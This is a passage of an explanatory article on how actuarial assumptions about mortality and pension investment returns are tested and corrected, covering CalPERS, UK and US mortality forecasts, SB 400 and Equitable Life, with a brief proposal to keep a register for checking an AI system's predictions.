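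A small total can hide a large error here too. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Gain/Loss Analysis for Pension Plans* (2025) gives an example in which a plan owed its retirees $39,000 more than the expected $12.05 million, a loss of 0.32%. Retirees who died produced a gain of $190,000, and those who survived produced a loss of $135,000 because a few of them had been expected to die. Both figures were ordinary, but the plan owed its new retirees $467,000 instead of the expected $398,000, a miss of 17%. The cause could be a real surprise, such as large final pay raises, or a mistake in the data.

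This makes gain and loss analysis good at finding bugs. The Academy lists checking the software and the membership data among the purposes of the analysis, and a fund that relied on an AI system would need both checks. A wrong benefit formula can show up within a year, long before anyone could tell whether the assumed death rates were right.

A single year's gain or loss is weak evidence about an actuary's assumptions, and one bad year in the markets proves almost nothing about the return assumption. Several losses in a row from the same cause are more worrying, but they are easy to read too much into. If gains and losses are equally likely and independent from year to year, the chance that five in a row have the same sign is 1 in 16. An actuary who tracks ten independent causes over five years therefore has a 48% chance of seeing at least one such run even if every assumption is correct.

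### What US standards ask for

Under the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 4* (2024), an actuary who calculates a pension plan's funding should normally perform a gain and loss analysis that at least separates investment results from everything else. An exception applies when the analysis would reveal little, such as for a small plan in which one person accounts for most of the liability.

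The Actuarial Standards Board's ASOP No. 27, *Selection of Assumptions for Measuring Pension Obligations* (2023), took effect in January 2025. Under it, each time actuaries value a plan, they should decide whether their earlier assumptions are still reasonable and review any recent gain and loss analyses. They should consider an experience study but don't have to do one. A reasonable assumption reflects relevant data and has no significant expected bias toward optimism or pessimism. Actuaries should not give undue weight to data that lack credibility, which ASOP No. 25 covers. They should also disclose the analysis behind each important assumption they choose.

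These rules govern how an actuary chooses an assumption. ASOP No. 27 accepts that different actuaries may reasonably choose different numbers, so an actuary can follow the standard and still choose an assumption that turns out to be badly wrong.

The standard also covers assumptions that someone else selected. The actuary should judge whether they are reasonable and identify in the report any that conflict significantly with the actuary's own judgment or that the actuary cannot assess. This rule would probably apply if the trustees in the hypothetical fund adopted an AI system's death rates directly. An actuary who could not find out how the system produced them might have to say so in the report.

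### What CalPERS changed

After this work, CalPERS changed its assumed death rates very little. It reports no change to the basic rates for male retirees and a minor one for women. Driscoll and Berberian nevertheless show a "proposed" set of male rates that fits better than the "current" one, perhaps because they were comparing the rates from before and after the 2021 study, which used the same four years of deaths. CalPERS also raised its assumption for price inflation from 2.3% to 2.5% a year and revised its assumptions about pay raises. In *Asset Liability Management* (2025), a paper for the board, CalPERS staff expect those two changes to increase costs for every group of members.

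Corrections also take years to affect contributions. The study's data end in June 2023, and the board approved the new assumptions in November 2025. The assumptions affect contributions from the state and schools in the 2026–27 fiscal year, and those from cities and other local agencies in 2027–28, four years after the data end. Lags can be longer in life insurance, where some industry studies rely on data more than a decade old, according to LIMRA's *Experience Studies Enter a New Era for Life Insurance*.

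### A prediction register for AI decisions

An organization could apply the same procedure to an AI system by keeping a register of the system's predictions. The proposal below is modeled on the actuarial steps.

For each decision, the organization would record the date, the version of the system, the data it used, the recommendation and what people actually did. It would also record a prediction that can be compared with the outcome, such as "a 4% chance of default within three years" rather than just "approve this loan". If a system doesn't produce probabilities, the organization should ask for them before acting. It should define the event in advance, including what counts as a default and who decides.

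A lender must keep its recorded predictions fixed. If it recalculates them with its latest model, it is no longer testing the model that made the decisions, and the new model may have been trained on the outcomes. The lender should also choose its segments and its rules for excluding data before results arrive, or it will be tempted to drop the unfavorable ones.

Exposure matters as much for loans as for pensions. A three-year loan made last month has had only one month to default, so comparing it with a three-year prediction would make the model look too pessimistic. The register therefore needs to include the defaults predicted for each month, so that the lender can add up how many it should have seen by now.

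Suppose a lender's register predicts 300 defaults among salaried borrowers and 100 among the self-employed, and the actual numbers are 285 and 140. The overall A/E ratio is 1.06, but for the self-employed it is 1.40. If defaults are independent, 140 is four standard deviations above the prediction, so the model is almost certainly wrong about this group. Yet limited fluctuation credibility gives 140 defaults a weight of only 0.36 and would raise the predicted rate by just 14%. If the lender knew from earlier models that ratios for such groups typically vary by 20%, *k* would be 25, the Bühlmann weight would be 0.85, and the increase would be 34%. A low credibility weight is therefore no reason to ignore an alarm. (The lender should also check whether self-employed people simply had a bad year, since their defaults are not really independent.)

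For the pension fund, each entry would list the deaths expected in every future year and the pension amounts expected to end with them, by age and sex, along with the assumed rate of mortality improvement. The fund could then compare deaths in 2036 with what the system predicted in 2026, even if the fund had replaced the assumption twice in between.

### What past experience leaves out

An experience study can test assumptions only against what has already happened to the people in it. California changed its rules on disability pensions for police officers and other safety workers in January 2013. More than a decade later, CalPERS reported that it still didn't have enough credible data to examine the effect. If an AI system recommended a new kind of benefit or loan, its evaluators would also lack data on the effects, even if the system's register covered many years of the old kind.

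CalPERS's study also leaves out the real return on investments, though it covers inflation and pay. The board sets the 6.8% discount rate through a separate process, so the study doesn't test what an appendix to ASOP No. 27 calls "arguably the most critical economic assumption".

Rare shifts are hard to handle even when they are in the data. Among men who worked for CalPERS employers outside safety jobs, off-duty deaths rose from 414 in 2019–20 to 611 in 2020–21, mainly because of COVID-19. In CalPERS's *2025 Review of PERF Actuarial Assumptions* (2025), staff told the board that deaths in the affected years "provided no value" for assessing death rates, and the study excluded them. Excluding them is defensible because the cause was known and deaths later fell. But CalPERS also justified it by showing that deaths in those years were above the earlier trend, and a rule that discards data for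 breaking the trend would also discard the start of a lasting change. This group still had 468 deaths in 2022–23, compared with 400 in 2018–19, though these counts don't adjust for changes in the group's size or age.

Repeated studies can fail to detect a slow trend. In the earlier example of a trend error, death rates fall by 2% a year instead of the assumed 1%. If an actuary resets the level of the assumed rates every four years to match recent deaths but keeps the assumed trend, the A/E ratio drifts from 1.00 to 0.96 between resets and averages about 0.98. With 2,000 deaths in each study, that average is within one standard error of 1.00. Each study shows a close match, but the forecast for 30 years ahead stays about 36% too high.

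Under ASOP No. 27, actuaries should include an assumption about future mortality improvement, and uncertainty alone does not justify setting it to zero. CalPERS assumes 80% of the improvement in a national projection published in 2021. Under its mortality rates, a 55-year-old man can expect to live another 29.0 years with no future improvement and 30.1 years with the assumed improvement. Past deaths support the first figure, but CalPERS won't be able to check the additional 1.1 years until the 2050s.

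## Why did mortality forecasts stay wrong for decades?

For about forty years, the UK's official forecasters started from up-to-date death rates but underestimated how fast they would fall. Each new forecast of life expectancy was usually higher than the last but still too low. By the time forecasters had caught up with the trend, it had changed, and their forecasts became too high. American actuaries overshot in the same way a few years later.

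### Forecasts that were too low

Oppers, Chikada and colleagues (2012), in the International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report*, plotted thirteen official UK forecasts of male life expectancy, made between 1971 and 2010, against what happened. They found that the forecasts were consistently too low, generally by a lot, although the latest ones were too recent to judge. The Office for National Statistics (2025) reviewed its own record and found that, after 20 years, projected life expectancy at birth was too low by an average of 2.5 years for men and 1.5 years for women.

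The 1975 projection underestimated the number of people aged 60 and over in 2011 by 2.6 million, according to the OBR's *The evolution of population projections since 1955*, a review by the UK's budget watchdog. Anyone who checked only the total population might not have noticed, because the projection overestimated both deaths and births up to 2013, deaths by almost 3 million and births by 3 million, and the two errors largely canceled out.

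Other countries' forecasters made similar mistakes. Oppers and colleagues cite a finding by Bongaarts and Bulatao (2000) that 20-year forecasts of life expectancy in Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United States were an average of three years too low. *Old and New Perspectives on Mortality Forecasting* (Bengtsson and Keilman, 2019) describes a study of 14 European countries whose official projections were 1.0 to 1.3 years too low after ten years and 3.2 to 3.4 years too low after twenty.

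If forecasters had assumed a steady pace that was too slow, the error would have roughly doubled between the tenth year and the twentieth. It nearly tripled, as one would expect if they assumed that improvement would fade and it didn't. (The comparison is rough, because recent forecasts have a ten-year error but no twenty-year error yet.)

All these figures are for life expectancy at birth, but a pension fund's costs depend more directly on life expectancy at retirement. Oppers and colleagues argue that forecasts of the latter were off by at least as much, because life expectancy at 65 in the Netherlands rose from 14 years in 1971 to 18 in 2010. That rise includes any increase that forecasters predicted, so the three-year figure is less certain for retirees.

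### Why forecasters expected a slowdown

Oppers and colleagues blame the errors on the assumption that the rise in life expectancy would slow. It continued at the same pace, partly because of medical advances. *Calibrating tomorrow* (2026), an article by the UK Government Actuary's Department, describes a cardiovascular "revolution" from the 1990s, when prevention, better drugs and quicker treatment sharply reduced deaths at older ages.

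Some statistical agencies built the assumption of a slowdown into their methods. In the 1990s, Finland's forecasters assumed that improvement would fade until life expectancy reached a target value, and Norway's did something similar, according to Bengtsson and Keilman. Sweden's forecasters took the historical rate of improvement and cut it for the years 2000 to 2050, first by 25% and later by 50%.

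An assumption like Sweden's can look fine for a long time. Suppose death rates keep falling by 2% a year, but forecasters assume they will fall by 1.5% a year for 25 years and by 1% a year for the next 25. The forecast death rates would be only 5% too high after ten years, but 46% too high after fifty.

Many forecasters believed life expectancy was approaching a limit. In 2001, Olshansky and colleagues warned that overly optimistic forecasts were already influencing public policy. A year later, Oeppen and Vaupel pointed out that the highest national life expectancy in the world had risen by about three months a year for 160 years, with no sign of slowing.

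More sophisticated models didn't solve the problem. The Lee-Carter model, which became standard after 1992, extrapolates past death rates and explained 93% of the variation in US mortality data. But Waldron's 2005 review for the US government, summarized by Bengtsson and Keilman, found that forecasts were systematically too low whatever the method, including Lee-Carter, and often traced the bias to expert opinion.

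### What three extra years cost

To estimate the cost of a typical error, Oppers and colleagues supposed that everyone lived three years longer than expected. They calculated that providing 60% to 80% of earlier income to people aged 65 and over for those extra years would cost, through 2050 and in today's money, about 50% of 2010 GDP in advanced economies and 25% in emerging ones. This is the cost to society, whether governments, employers or retirees pay it.

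Researchers used US company pension plans' filings from 1995 to 2007 to compare liabilities under different mortality tables, adjusting for factors such as discount rates and the number of members. Each additional year of life expectancy at 63 raised liabilities by about 3%, so if members lived three years longer than expected, liabilities would be about 9% higher, or $90 million more for a plan that thought it owed $1 billion.

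The filings also show that many plans didn't keep their current death rates up to date. Until shortly before 2007, most used a table from 1983. The government has required the 2007 table since 2008. Switching to it added 2.1 years to the assumed life expectancy of a 63-year-old man, which by the same rule raised liabilities by about 6%. These plans had a level error on top of any trend error, and they could have fixed much of the level error by adopting a newer table.

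### The slowdown arrives

Improvement finally slowed in about 2011. The Continuous Mortality Investigation (CMI), owned by the UK actuaries' professional body, tracks death rates in England and Wales, using five-year averages to smooth out the effects of flu and cold winters. By this measure, death rates fell by more than 2% a year for most of 2002 to 2011, but by only about 0.5% a year in the five-year periods ending in 2015 to 2019. After ten years of this slower decline, death rates would be 16% higher than a forecast that assumed they would keep falling by 2% a year.

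*Calibrating tomorrow* attributes much of the change to heart disease and stroke, where doctors had already made many of the easier gains. Dementia became a more common cause of death, and pressure on health and social care after the financial crisis probably contributed. Official forecasts became too optimistic even before the pandemic. The CMI's projection model, which many UK pension schemes use, shows the same reversal. Most new versions since 2015 have lowered projected life expectancy at 65.

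In April 2012, Oppers and colleagues wrote that mortality improvement had not slowed down, and recommended preparing for longer lives, in part by linking retirement ages to longevity. Improvement in the UK had already been slowing for about a year, but nobody could have known that this would last, and the ONS did not report a statistically significant slowdown until 2018. If a UK fund had added three years to its life expectancy forecasts in 2012 to correct for the historical bias, it would have made them worse.

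A long track record can even hide such a reversal. The ONS's 20-year average still shows that its projections are too low, because no projection made since 2010 is 20 years old yet. None of the overestimates will enter that average until the 2030s. Anyone who used it today to correct an AI system's forecasts would be adjusting for a bias that reversed more than a decade ago.

### The American overshoot

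The Society of Actuaries publishes tables of current death rates for US pension plans and, separately, scales that project how fast those rates will fall. In 2014 it issued a new table, RP-2014, and a new scale, MP-2014. Under the previous table, from 2000, a 65-year-old man could expect to live to 84.6 and a woman to 86.4. The 2014 update raised those ages to 86.6 and 88.8, according to BenefitsPRO's *New mortality tables may reduce pension liabilities* (2016).

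The data behind MP-2014 ended in 2009, just as improvement slowed. Across all ages, US death rates fell by about 1.5% a year from 2000 to 2009 and by about 0.5% a year from 2010 to 2019. The Society had planned to update the scale at least every three years, but it issued a new one after a year, when two more years of data became available (Society of Actuaries, *Mortality Improvement Scale MP-2015*, 2015). It then published an update every year through 2021. The table shows how each update changed the value of a lifetime pension (Society of Actuaries, *Mortality Improvement Scale MP-2021*, 2021).

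| Scale | Years of data added | Women aged 65 | Men aged 65 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MP-2015 | 2010–2011 | −1.7% | −1.4% |
| MP-2016 | 2012–2014 | −1.3% | −1.5% |
| MP-2017 | 2015 | −0.6% | −0.7% |
| MP-2018 | 2016 | −0.2% | −0.4% |
| MP-2019 | 2017 | −0.3% | −0.2% |
| MP-2020 | 2018 | −0.5% | −0.6% |
| MP-2021 | 2019 | +0.3% | +0.2% |

Together, the six cuts lowered the value of a pension by about 4.5% for women and 4.7% for men at age 65, and by about 11% for women and 10% for men at age 85. Over the six years after 2014, a plan that had raised its contributions that year to cover longer lives would have turned out to need less of the money than expected.

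New data caused only part of this. The 2016 update also changed some of the model's settings, and the 2020 cut came mainly from a new long-term rate of improvement that the Society's committee chose.

### Why the revisions kept going the same way

Six changes in a row would all go the same way by chance only once in 32 times. Such a run suggests that each revision was too small. A forecaster who can predict another cut has good reason to make it now.

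The method made the revisions gradual. The Society smooths death rates across several years, gives less weight to the latest two, and blends the recent trend into a long-term rate over 10 to 20 years. A few years of slow improvement therefore have only a modest effect at first. A more responsive method would have reflected the slowdown sooner, but it would also have reacted to every bad flu season. The Society also offers a smoother version of its model, which gives steadier results from year to year but responds even more slowly to real changes.

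New data affect the long-term rate much less. The CMI's model estimates recent improvement from deaths, but its users choose the long-term rate themselves. They often use 1.5% a year, though the CMI doesn't recommend a value. Historical data don't settle what the rate should be, because the result depends on which years a forecaster includes. For Americans aged 65 to 74, the Society found a best-fit improvement of 0.94% a year from 1940 to 1980 and 1.52% from 1980 to 2017. After 30 years, projected death rates would be 19% higher with the lower rate than with the higher one. The committee based its own choice on 1950 to 2017, but other periods would also have been sensible.

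Institutions also have reasons to leave the long-term rate alone. The ONS used 1.2% a year in its projections from 2010 until it adopted 1.1% in the 2022-based set. It consulted an expert panel for its latest projections and kept 1.1%, because it changes assumptions only with strong justification. This makes successive projections easier to compare. But a trend error can take more than a decade to show up clearly, so waiting for strong evidence means keeping a wrong rate for at least that long.

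An AI system could repeat this pattern even if a fund retrained it on new death data every month. Its long-term trend might still come from a setting its developers chose, or from expert opinion in its training data. That opinion could have the same bias Waldron found in official forecasts.

### Were the forecasts reasonable at the time?

The ONS says that its projections "are not forecasts" and don't predict the effects of future policies or economic changes. This is a fair warning about how to use them, but it doesn't explain why the errors were so one-sided. The government relies on these figures to plan the State Pension, so in practice it needs them to be good forecasts.

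A better defense of the forecasters is that their long list of failures is weaker evidence against them than it seems. The UK forecasts made in 1981, 1985 and 1989 were all too low partly because of the same medical advances in the 1990s. Only two separate 20-year periods fit between 1971 and 2011, and two errors in the same direction could easily be chance. Data from more countries adds less evidence than it seems to, because the same treatments spread to all of them.

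Some of those advances were also impossible to see in past data. In the 1980s, investors began buying life insurance policies from people with AIDS, paying them cash and collecting the death benefit when they died. Without treatment, median survival after a diagnosis was 6 to 19 months. Effective HIV drugs arrived in the mid-1990s, many patients recovered, and the investors had to keep paying premiums for years. The investors' survival estimates may have been accurate when they made them.

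The forecasts of the 1970s are easier to excuse on these grounds than those of the 1990s. By the 1990s, forecasters had several times seen an expected slowdown fail to arrive, and continuing the recent trend would have worked better. The bias was well documented by 2007, when Shaw reviewed 50 years of UK projections and found that they had systematically underestimated improvement (cited in Mayhew, 2013, *A new method of projecting populations*). But in 2011, continuing the recent trend would have been a mistake.

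The OBR distinguishes between misjudging a long-term trend and missing a turning point, and it is hard to guard against both. Forecasters who rely on recent data will follow a lasting trend but miss the turn, while those who always expect a slowdown may be wrong for forty years before one arrives.

The narrow range of outcomes that forecasters showed is harder to defend. In the ONS's 2022-based projections, the "high" scenario for life expectancy assumed that death rates would fall by 1.5% a year in the long term, although they had fallen by more than 2% a year in England and Wales for most of 2002 to 2011. The ONS has since raised the figure to 1.9%. The "low" scenario uses 0.5%, about the pace of the late 2010s, so it isn't especially pessimistic either. The ONS says these scenarios are not upper and lower limits, and *Calibrating tomorrow* warns that the real range is probably much wider.

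### Forecasting after the pandemic

The UK may have reached another turning point in mortality. Death rates in England and Wales were the lowest on record in 2025, and CMI (2026) raised projected life expectancy at 65 by about eight weeks for men and six for women. CMI's *England & Wales mortality monitor* (2026) reports that death rates in the first half of 2026 were a further 2.4% lower than a year earlier. Professional Pensions' *Mortality rates in 2026 continue to hit record lows, CMI finds* (2026) reports that rates for the first three quarters of 2026 were also the lowest on record.

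It is too early to tell whether fast improvement has returned. In 2023, death rates were about the same as the average for 2015 to 2019, and by 2025 they were 6% below it. That is an improvement of about 3% a year since 2023, but only about 0.8% a year since the middle of the 2015 to 2019 period. The chair of the CMI's projections committee said that low numbers of deaths from flu and pneumonia had helped in the first half of 2026 (CMI, 2026). Those numbers could easily rise again.

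Critics had recently worried about the opposite error. The Social Market Foundation, a think tank, noted that the ONS had cut its expected annual gain in life expectancy from 0.18 years in the 2012 projections to 0.12 in the 2022-based set, and argued that even this was far above recent gains. The ONS has kept nearly the same outlook in its latest projections. Its experts judged that death rates had generally returned to their pre-pandemic path, so it made no special adjustment for COVID-19.

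US actuaries have been more cautious. The Society of Actuaries has not issued a new mortality improvement scale since MP-2021, and its model still excludes data from 2020 onward when estimating trends, according to its *Overview of the 2026 Updates to the Mortality Improvement Model (MIM)* (2026). Its *RPEC 2025 Mortality Improvement Update* (2025) says that the committee might wait for five years of post-pandemic data, in which case the next scale would probably arrive in late 2029. The update also mentions the option of filling in 2020 to 2022 with the deaths that MP-2021 predicted. This would remove the pandemic's effect, but the new forecast would then be based partly on the old one.

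MP-2021 has been fairly accurate so far. In the year to June 2025, deaths among Americans aged 65 and over were 1.3% above what it predicted. With the previous year's population estimates, the gap would have been 2.1%. Even in a country with millions of deaths, small changes in population estimates can remove more than a third of an apparent error.

Congress has limited how much mortality improvement private pension plans can assume. The official 2026 mortality tables use the MP-2021 scale but cap improvement at 0.78% a year and assume none from 2020 to 2023, according to the consultancy Mercer. MP-2021's own long-term rates are higher, between 1.10% and 1.35% for people up to age 80. If MP-2021 is right, these plans will again underestimate how long their members live.

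## Why were pension return assumptions so slow to change?

US public pension plans assumed an average annual investment return of 8.07% in 2001 and 6.88% in 2026, according to *State of Pensions 2026*, a review of 253 state and local plans by the nonprofit Equable Institute. Most of the drop came late in that period. *Public Pension Plan Investment Return Assumptions* (2024), from the National Association of State Retirement Administrators (NASRA), covers 131 plans and puts their median assumption at 8.0% as late as fiscal 2010, after the financial crisis.

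Even decades of returns can't show that an assumption of 8% is a point too high, so no plan ever had clear proof that its assumption was wrong. Lowering the assumption was also expensive. NASRA cites an estimate that lowering it by a quarter of a point raises a plan's yearly cost by 2% of pay, or 3% if pensions rise automatically with the cost of living. For a government with a $1 billion payroll, that is $20 million to $30 million a year.

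### How the window changes the verdict

Recent returns look excellent or slightly disappointing against the current median assumption of 7.0%, depending on the starting year. *How Your Public DB Plan Compares* (2026), by the investment consultancy Callan, reports that the median public plan lost 9.5% in the fiscal year ending June 30, 2022, then gained 8.9%, 10.6%, 11.0% and 14.7% in the next four years. The average return in fiscal 2021 was 27%, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts (2025).

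| Period ending in 2026 | Return per year | Compared with 7.0% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 14.7% | far above |
| 4 years | about 11.3% | well above |
| 5 years | 6.9% | just below |
| 6 years | about 10% | well above |
| 10 years | 8.7% | above |

The one-year and five-year figures are Callan's medians. The four-year figure compounds Callan's yearly medians, the six-year figure adds Pew's average for 2021, and the ten-year figure is Equable's average, which is partly an estimate. The sources also differ on returns for individual years. Equable puts the average return for 2026 at only 9.4%, perhaps because it projects from market benchmarks and includes plans that are partway through their fiscal year.

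Ten years of returns is also too short a record to give a stable answer about whether an assumption is realistic. *The Return Expectations of Public Pension Funds* (Andonov and Rauh, 2021) studied 228 plans that reported between 2014 and 2017. These plans had earned an average of about 6.6% a year over the previous decade, which included the 2008 crash, and they expected between 7.5% and 8.2% in the future. Compared with the previous decade's returns, plans' assumptions looked too optimistic in 2015 and look too cautious in 2026.

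The returns themselves are partly estimates. Private equity and real estate have no daily market price, so fund managers value them with models. Equable calculates that assets valued this way made up 27% of public plans' investments in 2025, up from an average of 9% between 2001 and 2007.

### The plans' defense and the critics' case

Plans and their advisers argue that a long-term assumption should be judged over the long term. NASRA notes that actuaries mainly look 20 to 30 years ahead, partly to keep costs stable. It adds that errors in either direction are unfair. If the assumption is too low, today's taxpayers pay too much and future taxpayers too little. *Amid Inflation and Market Volatility, Public Pensions Show Long‑Term Strength* (2026), published by NCPERS, a trade association for public plans, also emphasizes longer-term results. Callan reports that the median plan beat 7.0% in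 64% of rolling ten-year periods.

That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Ten-year periods that start a year apart share nine years, so a long list of them contains only a few independent results. The 7.0% hurdle is also lower than the returns plans assumed in the 2000s.

A better argument for changing assumptions slowly is that forecasts also change. According to a survey of investment firms that Equable cites, the chance that a typical fund would earn at least 6.5% a year over ten years was about 40% going into 2022. Interest rates then rose, and by 2025 the chance was more than 50%. A plan that had cut its assumption sharply in 2021 might have wanted to reverse the cut four years later. But even in the 2025 survey, the chance of earning 7% was below 50%.

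Critics say the assumptions tend to be optimistic even for their time. The Center for Retirement Research's *Impact of Public Sector Assumed Returns on Investment Choices* finds that, for any given mix of investments, public plans assume returns at the high end of what investment professionals expect. It also finds that public plans hold more risky assets than private plans, after adjusting for other differences.

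NASRA's figures support part of this criticism. Between fiscal 2002 and 2022, the average assumed return after inflation rose from 4.21% to 4.44%. Plans lowered their nominal assumptions only because they expected less inflation. NASRA attributes the rise partly to larger holdings of private equity and similar assets, which usually have higher expected returns. These assets are also riskier, so the plans kept their target achievable partly by taking more risk.

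Some economists object to discounting pensions at the return a plan hopes to earn on risky assets, even if the plan forecasts the average return accurately. The plan can still earn less than the average, and it owes the pensions regardless. For the $10,000 payment in the earlier example, discounting at 5% instead of 7% would raise the debt recorded today from $2,584 to $3,769.

Equable traced the causes of $1.33 trillion in public pension shortfalls since 2000. Changes in actuarial assumptions account for 36%, returns below the assumption for 26%, and interest that outpaced contributions for 21%. Lowering the assumed return puts existing debt on the books rather than creating new debt. Government employers now contribute about 32% of payroll, up from 9% in 2001, and more than two-thirds of the current contribution pays down past shortfalls.

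The plans' assumptions were higher than those of professional forecasters who had the same data. The plans are right that one bad year, or even one bad decade, is a poor reason to change a 30-year assumption, but this doesn't explain the difference.

### CalPERS and SB 400

California shows how much can depend on one return assumption. In 1999, CalPERS sponsored a law, SB 400, that raised pensions for more than 200,000 state employees. The law let highway patrol officers retire at 50 with 3% of salary for each year of service instead of 2%. CalPERS projected that the state's yearly contributions would not rise for 11 years. Over that period, the state had to pay $18 billion more in total, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The pension gap*.

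CalPERS looked well funded at the time. Calpensions' *How CalPERS-sponsored bill increased pensions* (2019) recounts that the fund had earned an average of 13.5% a year for a decade, and that its state and school plans held between 100% and 139% of the assets they needed. CalPERS told legislators that surplus assets and continued strong returns would cover the new benefits, and its board president promised that the benefits would not cost "a dime of additional taxpayer money."

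CalPERS had tested this claim. A state official sitting in for a board member asked what would happen if the long boom ended, and the chief actuary, Ronald Seeling, prepared three scenarios for the next decade:

| Average yearly return | State's yearly contribution |
| --- | --- |
| 12.1% | nothing |
| 8.25% (the official assumption) | about $650 million, $110 million less than at the time |
| 4.4% | $3.9 billion after ten years |

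Seeling told a board committee in May 1999 that the low scenario would be "fairly catastrophic." The Los Angeles Times found in the meeting transcripts that the discussion ended within minutes and the board didn't return to it. According to Calpensions, legislators never saw the low scenario. The governor's negotiators did, and used it to bargain for slightly smaller pensions for some workers. The bill passed the Senate unanimously and the Assembly by 70 votes to 7.

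CalPERS then earned an average of 3.1% a year over ten years, and in 2009 the state contributed $3.9 billion. The match with Seeling's low scenario is partly luck, because returns were even worse than he assumed. CalPERS had also decided in 2005 to spread investment gains and losses over 15 years instead of three when setting contributions, which probably delayed some of the increase. The actuaries' model was still good enough to show the danger, but the board relied on the scenario in which the new benefits were free.

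Critics often blame the whole increase on SB 400, but CalPERS's own breakdown of the rise in state contributions between 1997 and 2014 gives the law a smaller part:

- 46% came from investment results, together with changes in demographic assumptions, actuarial methods and contributions.
- 31% came from a larger payroll.
- 18% came from SB 400.
- 5% came from other benefit changes.

CalPERS sponsored the law, so it had a reason to prefer a small figure. The breakdown also covers only the state's payments, but many cities later gave their police and firefighters the highway patrol's formula. The causes overlap too, because a larger pension promise takes more money to fund when returns are poor.

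Rough arithmetic still supports the emphasis on returns. CalPERS had $159 billion in 1999, including money for local governments. Without contributions or payments, it would have grown over ten years to about $351 billion at 8.25%, but to only $216 billion at 3.1%. The $135 billion difference is far larger than anything the state saved or spent on the new benefits in those years.

Contribution cuts also added to the shortfall. The state paid CalPERS $1.2 billion in fiscal 1997, $776 million in 1998, and only $160 million in each of the next two years. If it had kept paying $1.2 billion a year, the fund would have received about $2.5 billion more by 2000. At 3.1% a year, that money would have grown to about $3.4 billion a decade later, which would have reduced the shortfall but not prevented it.

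The cuts also distort comparisons. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state's $5.4 billion bill was more than 30 times what it paid in 2000, but the state paid almost nothing that year. The bill was only four and a half times what it paid in 1997.

CalPERS's actuaries also struggled to measure how the new benefits changed retirement behavior. They expected more people to retire after 2000, and when few did, they lowered the assumption. Retirements then exceeded the revised forecast by 50% in 2004–05 and by 26% in 2005–06, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Analysis of the 2008-09 Budget Bill* (2008). The original assumption may have been wrong only about when retirements would rise.

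The same analysis criticized CalPERS for changing how it described its finances. CalPERS set contributions using a smoothed value of its assets, which gave a shortfall of $29 billion in June 2006. In 2007 it began publicizing a figure based on market prices, which put the shortfall at $17 billion. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises California's legislature, warned that this might mislead people into thinking the state could cut contributions or raise pensions again. It published the warning shortly before the market crash, and CalPERS's investments lost 24% in 2009.

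### Who gains from a high assumption

A high return assumption makes a pension look cheaper today. Governments can contribute less, unions can win better benefits, and officials can avoid raising taxes. If returns disappoint, governments have to raise contributions years later, often after the people who chose the assumption have left. California's governor and the chairman of CalPERS's board both left their posts in 2003, when the increases were only beginning.

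The board that sets a pension plan's return assumption may have no member who represents the taxpayers who will have to pay. Public employees choose six of CalPERS's 13 board members, and the others are elected officials and their appointees. Seeling later said that nobody had really represented taxpayers on the board. A retirement board sets the return assumption in most of the plans that NASRA lists, but in Minnesota the legislature sets it and also has to find the money for contributions.

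These arrangements create a motive for optimism, but that doesn't prove the motive influenced anyone. Andonov and Rauh looked for its effects in the returns that plans expected from each type of investment, which accounting rules have required plans to publish since 2014. They found that plans with larger shortfalls expected higher returns, by 0.16 percentage points for each additional shortfall equal to one year of the sponsoring government's revenue. Most of this difference came from assuming higher inflation.

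A plan's own past returns also mattered. If one plan had earned a percentage point more per year than another over the past decade, it expected about 0.30 points more in the future, even after the researchers adjusted for its mix of investments, the volatility of its past returns and its shortfall. Plans that did well in one year tended to do well again the next, but the advantage then disappeared or reversed, so lasting differences in investment skill don't justify the higher expectations. Greater risk-taking didn't explain the pattern either.

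The link between a plan's past returns and its return assumptions was stronger where investment executives had served longer and so experienced more of those returns. Their length of service accounted for about a third of the effect. Plans also acted on these assumptions. Each extra percentage point of past return was associated with a target allocation to risky assets about two percentage points higher.

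Andonov and Rauh compare plans with one another over only four years, so their results can't show whether public plans as a whole expected too much. The expected returns they study also differ from the official assumptions that determine contributions. Investment staff usually prepare the expected returns, while the board sets the official assumptions with its actuaries. In 2014, 49 plans had the same official rate of 7.50%, but their expected returns ranged from 7.19% to 11.32%.

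The study still suggests that self-interest was not the only cause. Some of the optimism seems to have been sincere, and people who expect a lucky decade's returns to continue will not feel that they are distorting their assumptions. In 1999, CalPERS's board had seen a run of 13.5% returns, and it also had members who stood to gain from believing that such returns would last.

Lowering the assumption is cheaper after a good year, because unexpected gains offset the extra cost. CalPERS adopted a policy in 2017 to lower its assumption after sufficiently strong returns. Georgia's main plan for state employees cuts its rate by a tenth of a point after each year that beats the assumption, until the rate reaches 7.0%. Yet Equable notes that reductions nationwide have stalled in the last few years, even though returns have beaten the target four years in a row. After such returns, a board can easily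 persuade itself that the old assumption was right.

### Equitable Life's guarantees

Equitable Life, a British insurer founded in 1762, made a similar mistake with the pension policies it sold from 1957 to 1988, which guaranteed a minimum rate for turning savings into a lifetime income. A typical policy guaranteed £10 a year for every £100 saved (Baranoff and O'Brien, 2016, *Equitable Life U.K.*). Customers could take the market rate at retirement if it was better, and Equitable charged nothing extra for the guarantee.

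Equitable's most expensive promises date from 1975, when it raised its guaranteed rates to compete for customers. It sold policies at those rates until 1988. Falling interest rates pushed market rates below the guarantee in late 1993, and they stayed below it from 1995. Rising life expectancy made the promises even more expensive. A 65-year-old man buying a lifetime income could expect to live another 14.9 years in 1975, and another 17.6 in 2000.

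Suppose a customer retired with £100,000 when the market rate was 9% and the guaranteed rate was 10%. The market rate would give £9,000 a year and the guarantee £10,000. Equitable would need £111,111 to buy the guaranteed income, which is £11,111 more than the customer had saved.

Equitable avoided the cost by changing another part of the payout. Up to a fifth of the £100,000 might be a final bonus, which the directors set when the customer retired. If the customer chose the guaranteed rate, Equitable cut the bonus until the income was £9,000 again. The guarantee then cost nothing, so Equitable recorded no liability for it.

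This error was much easier to spot than a wrong return assumption, because from late 1993 anyone could compare the guaranteed rate with the market rate without statistics. It was unclear whether the directors could lawfully cut the bonus, and Equitable didn't seek legal advice on this until 1998. According to the Equitable Life Inquiry's *Annuity Guarantees and the Hyman Case*, an actuary at the company warned in November 1993 that customers might think the practice underhand and suggested alternatives, which two more senior actuaries rejected.

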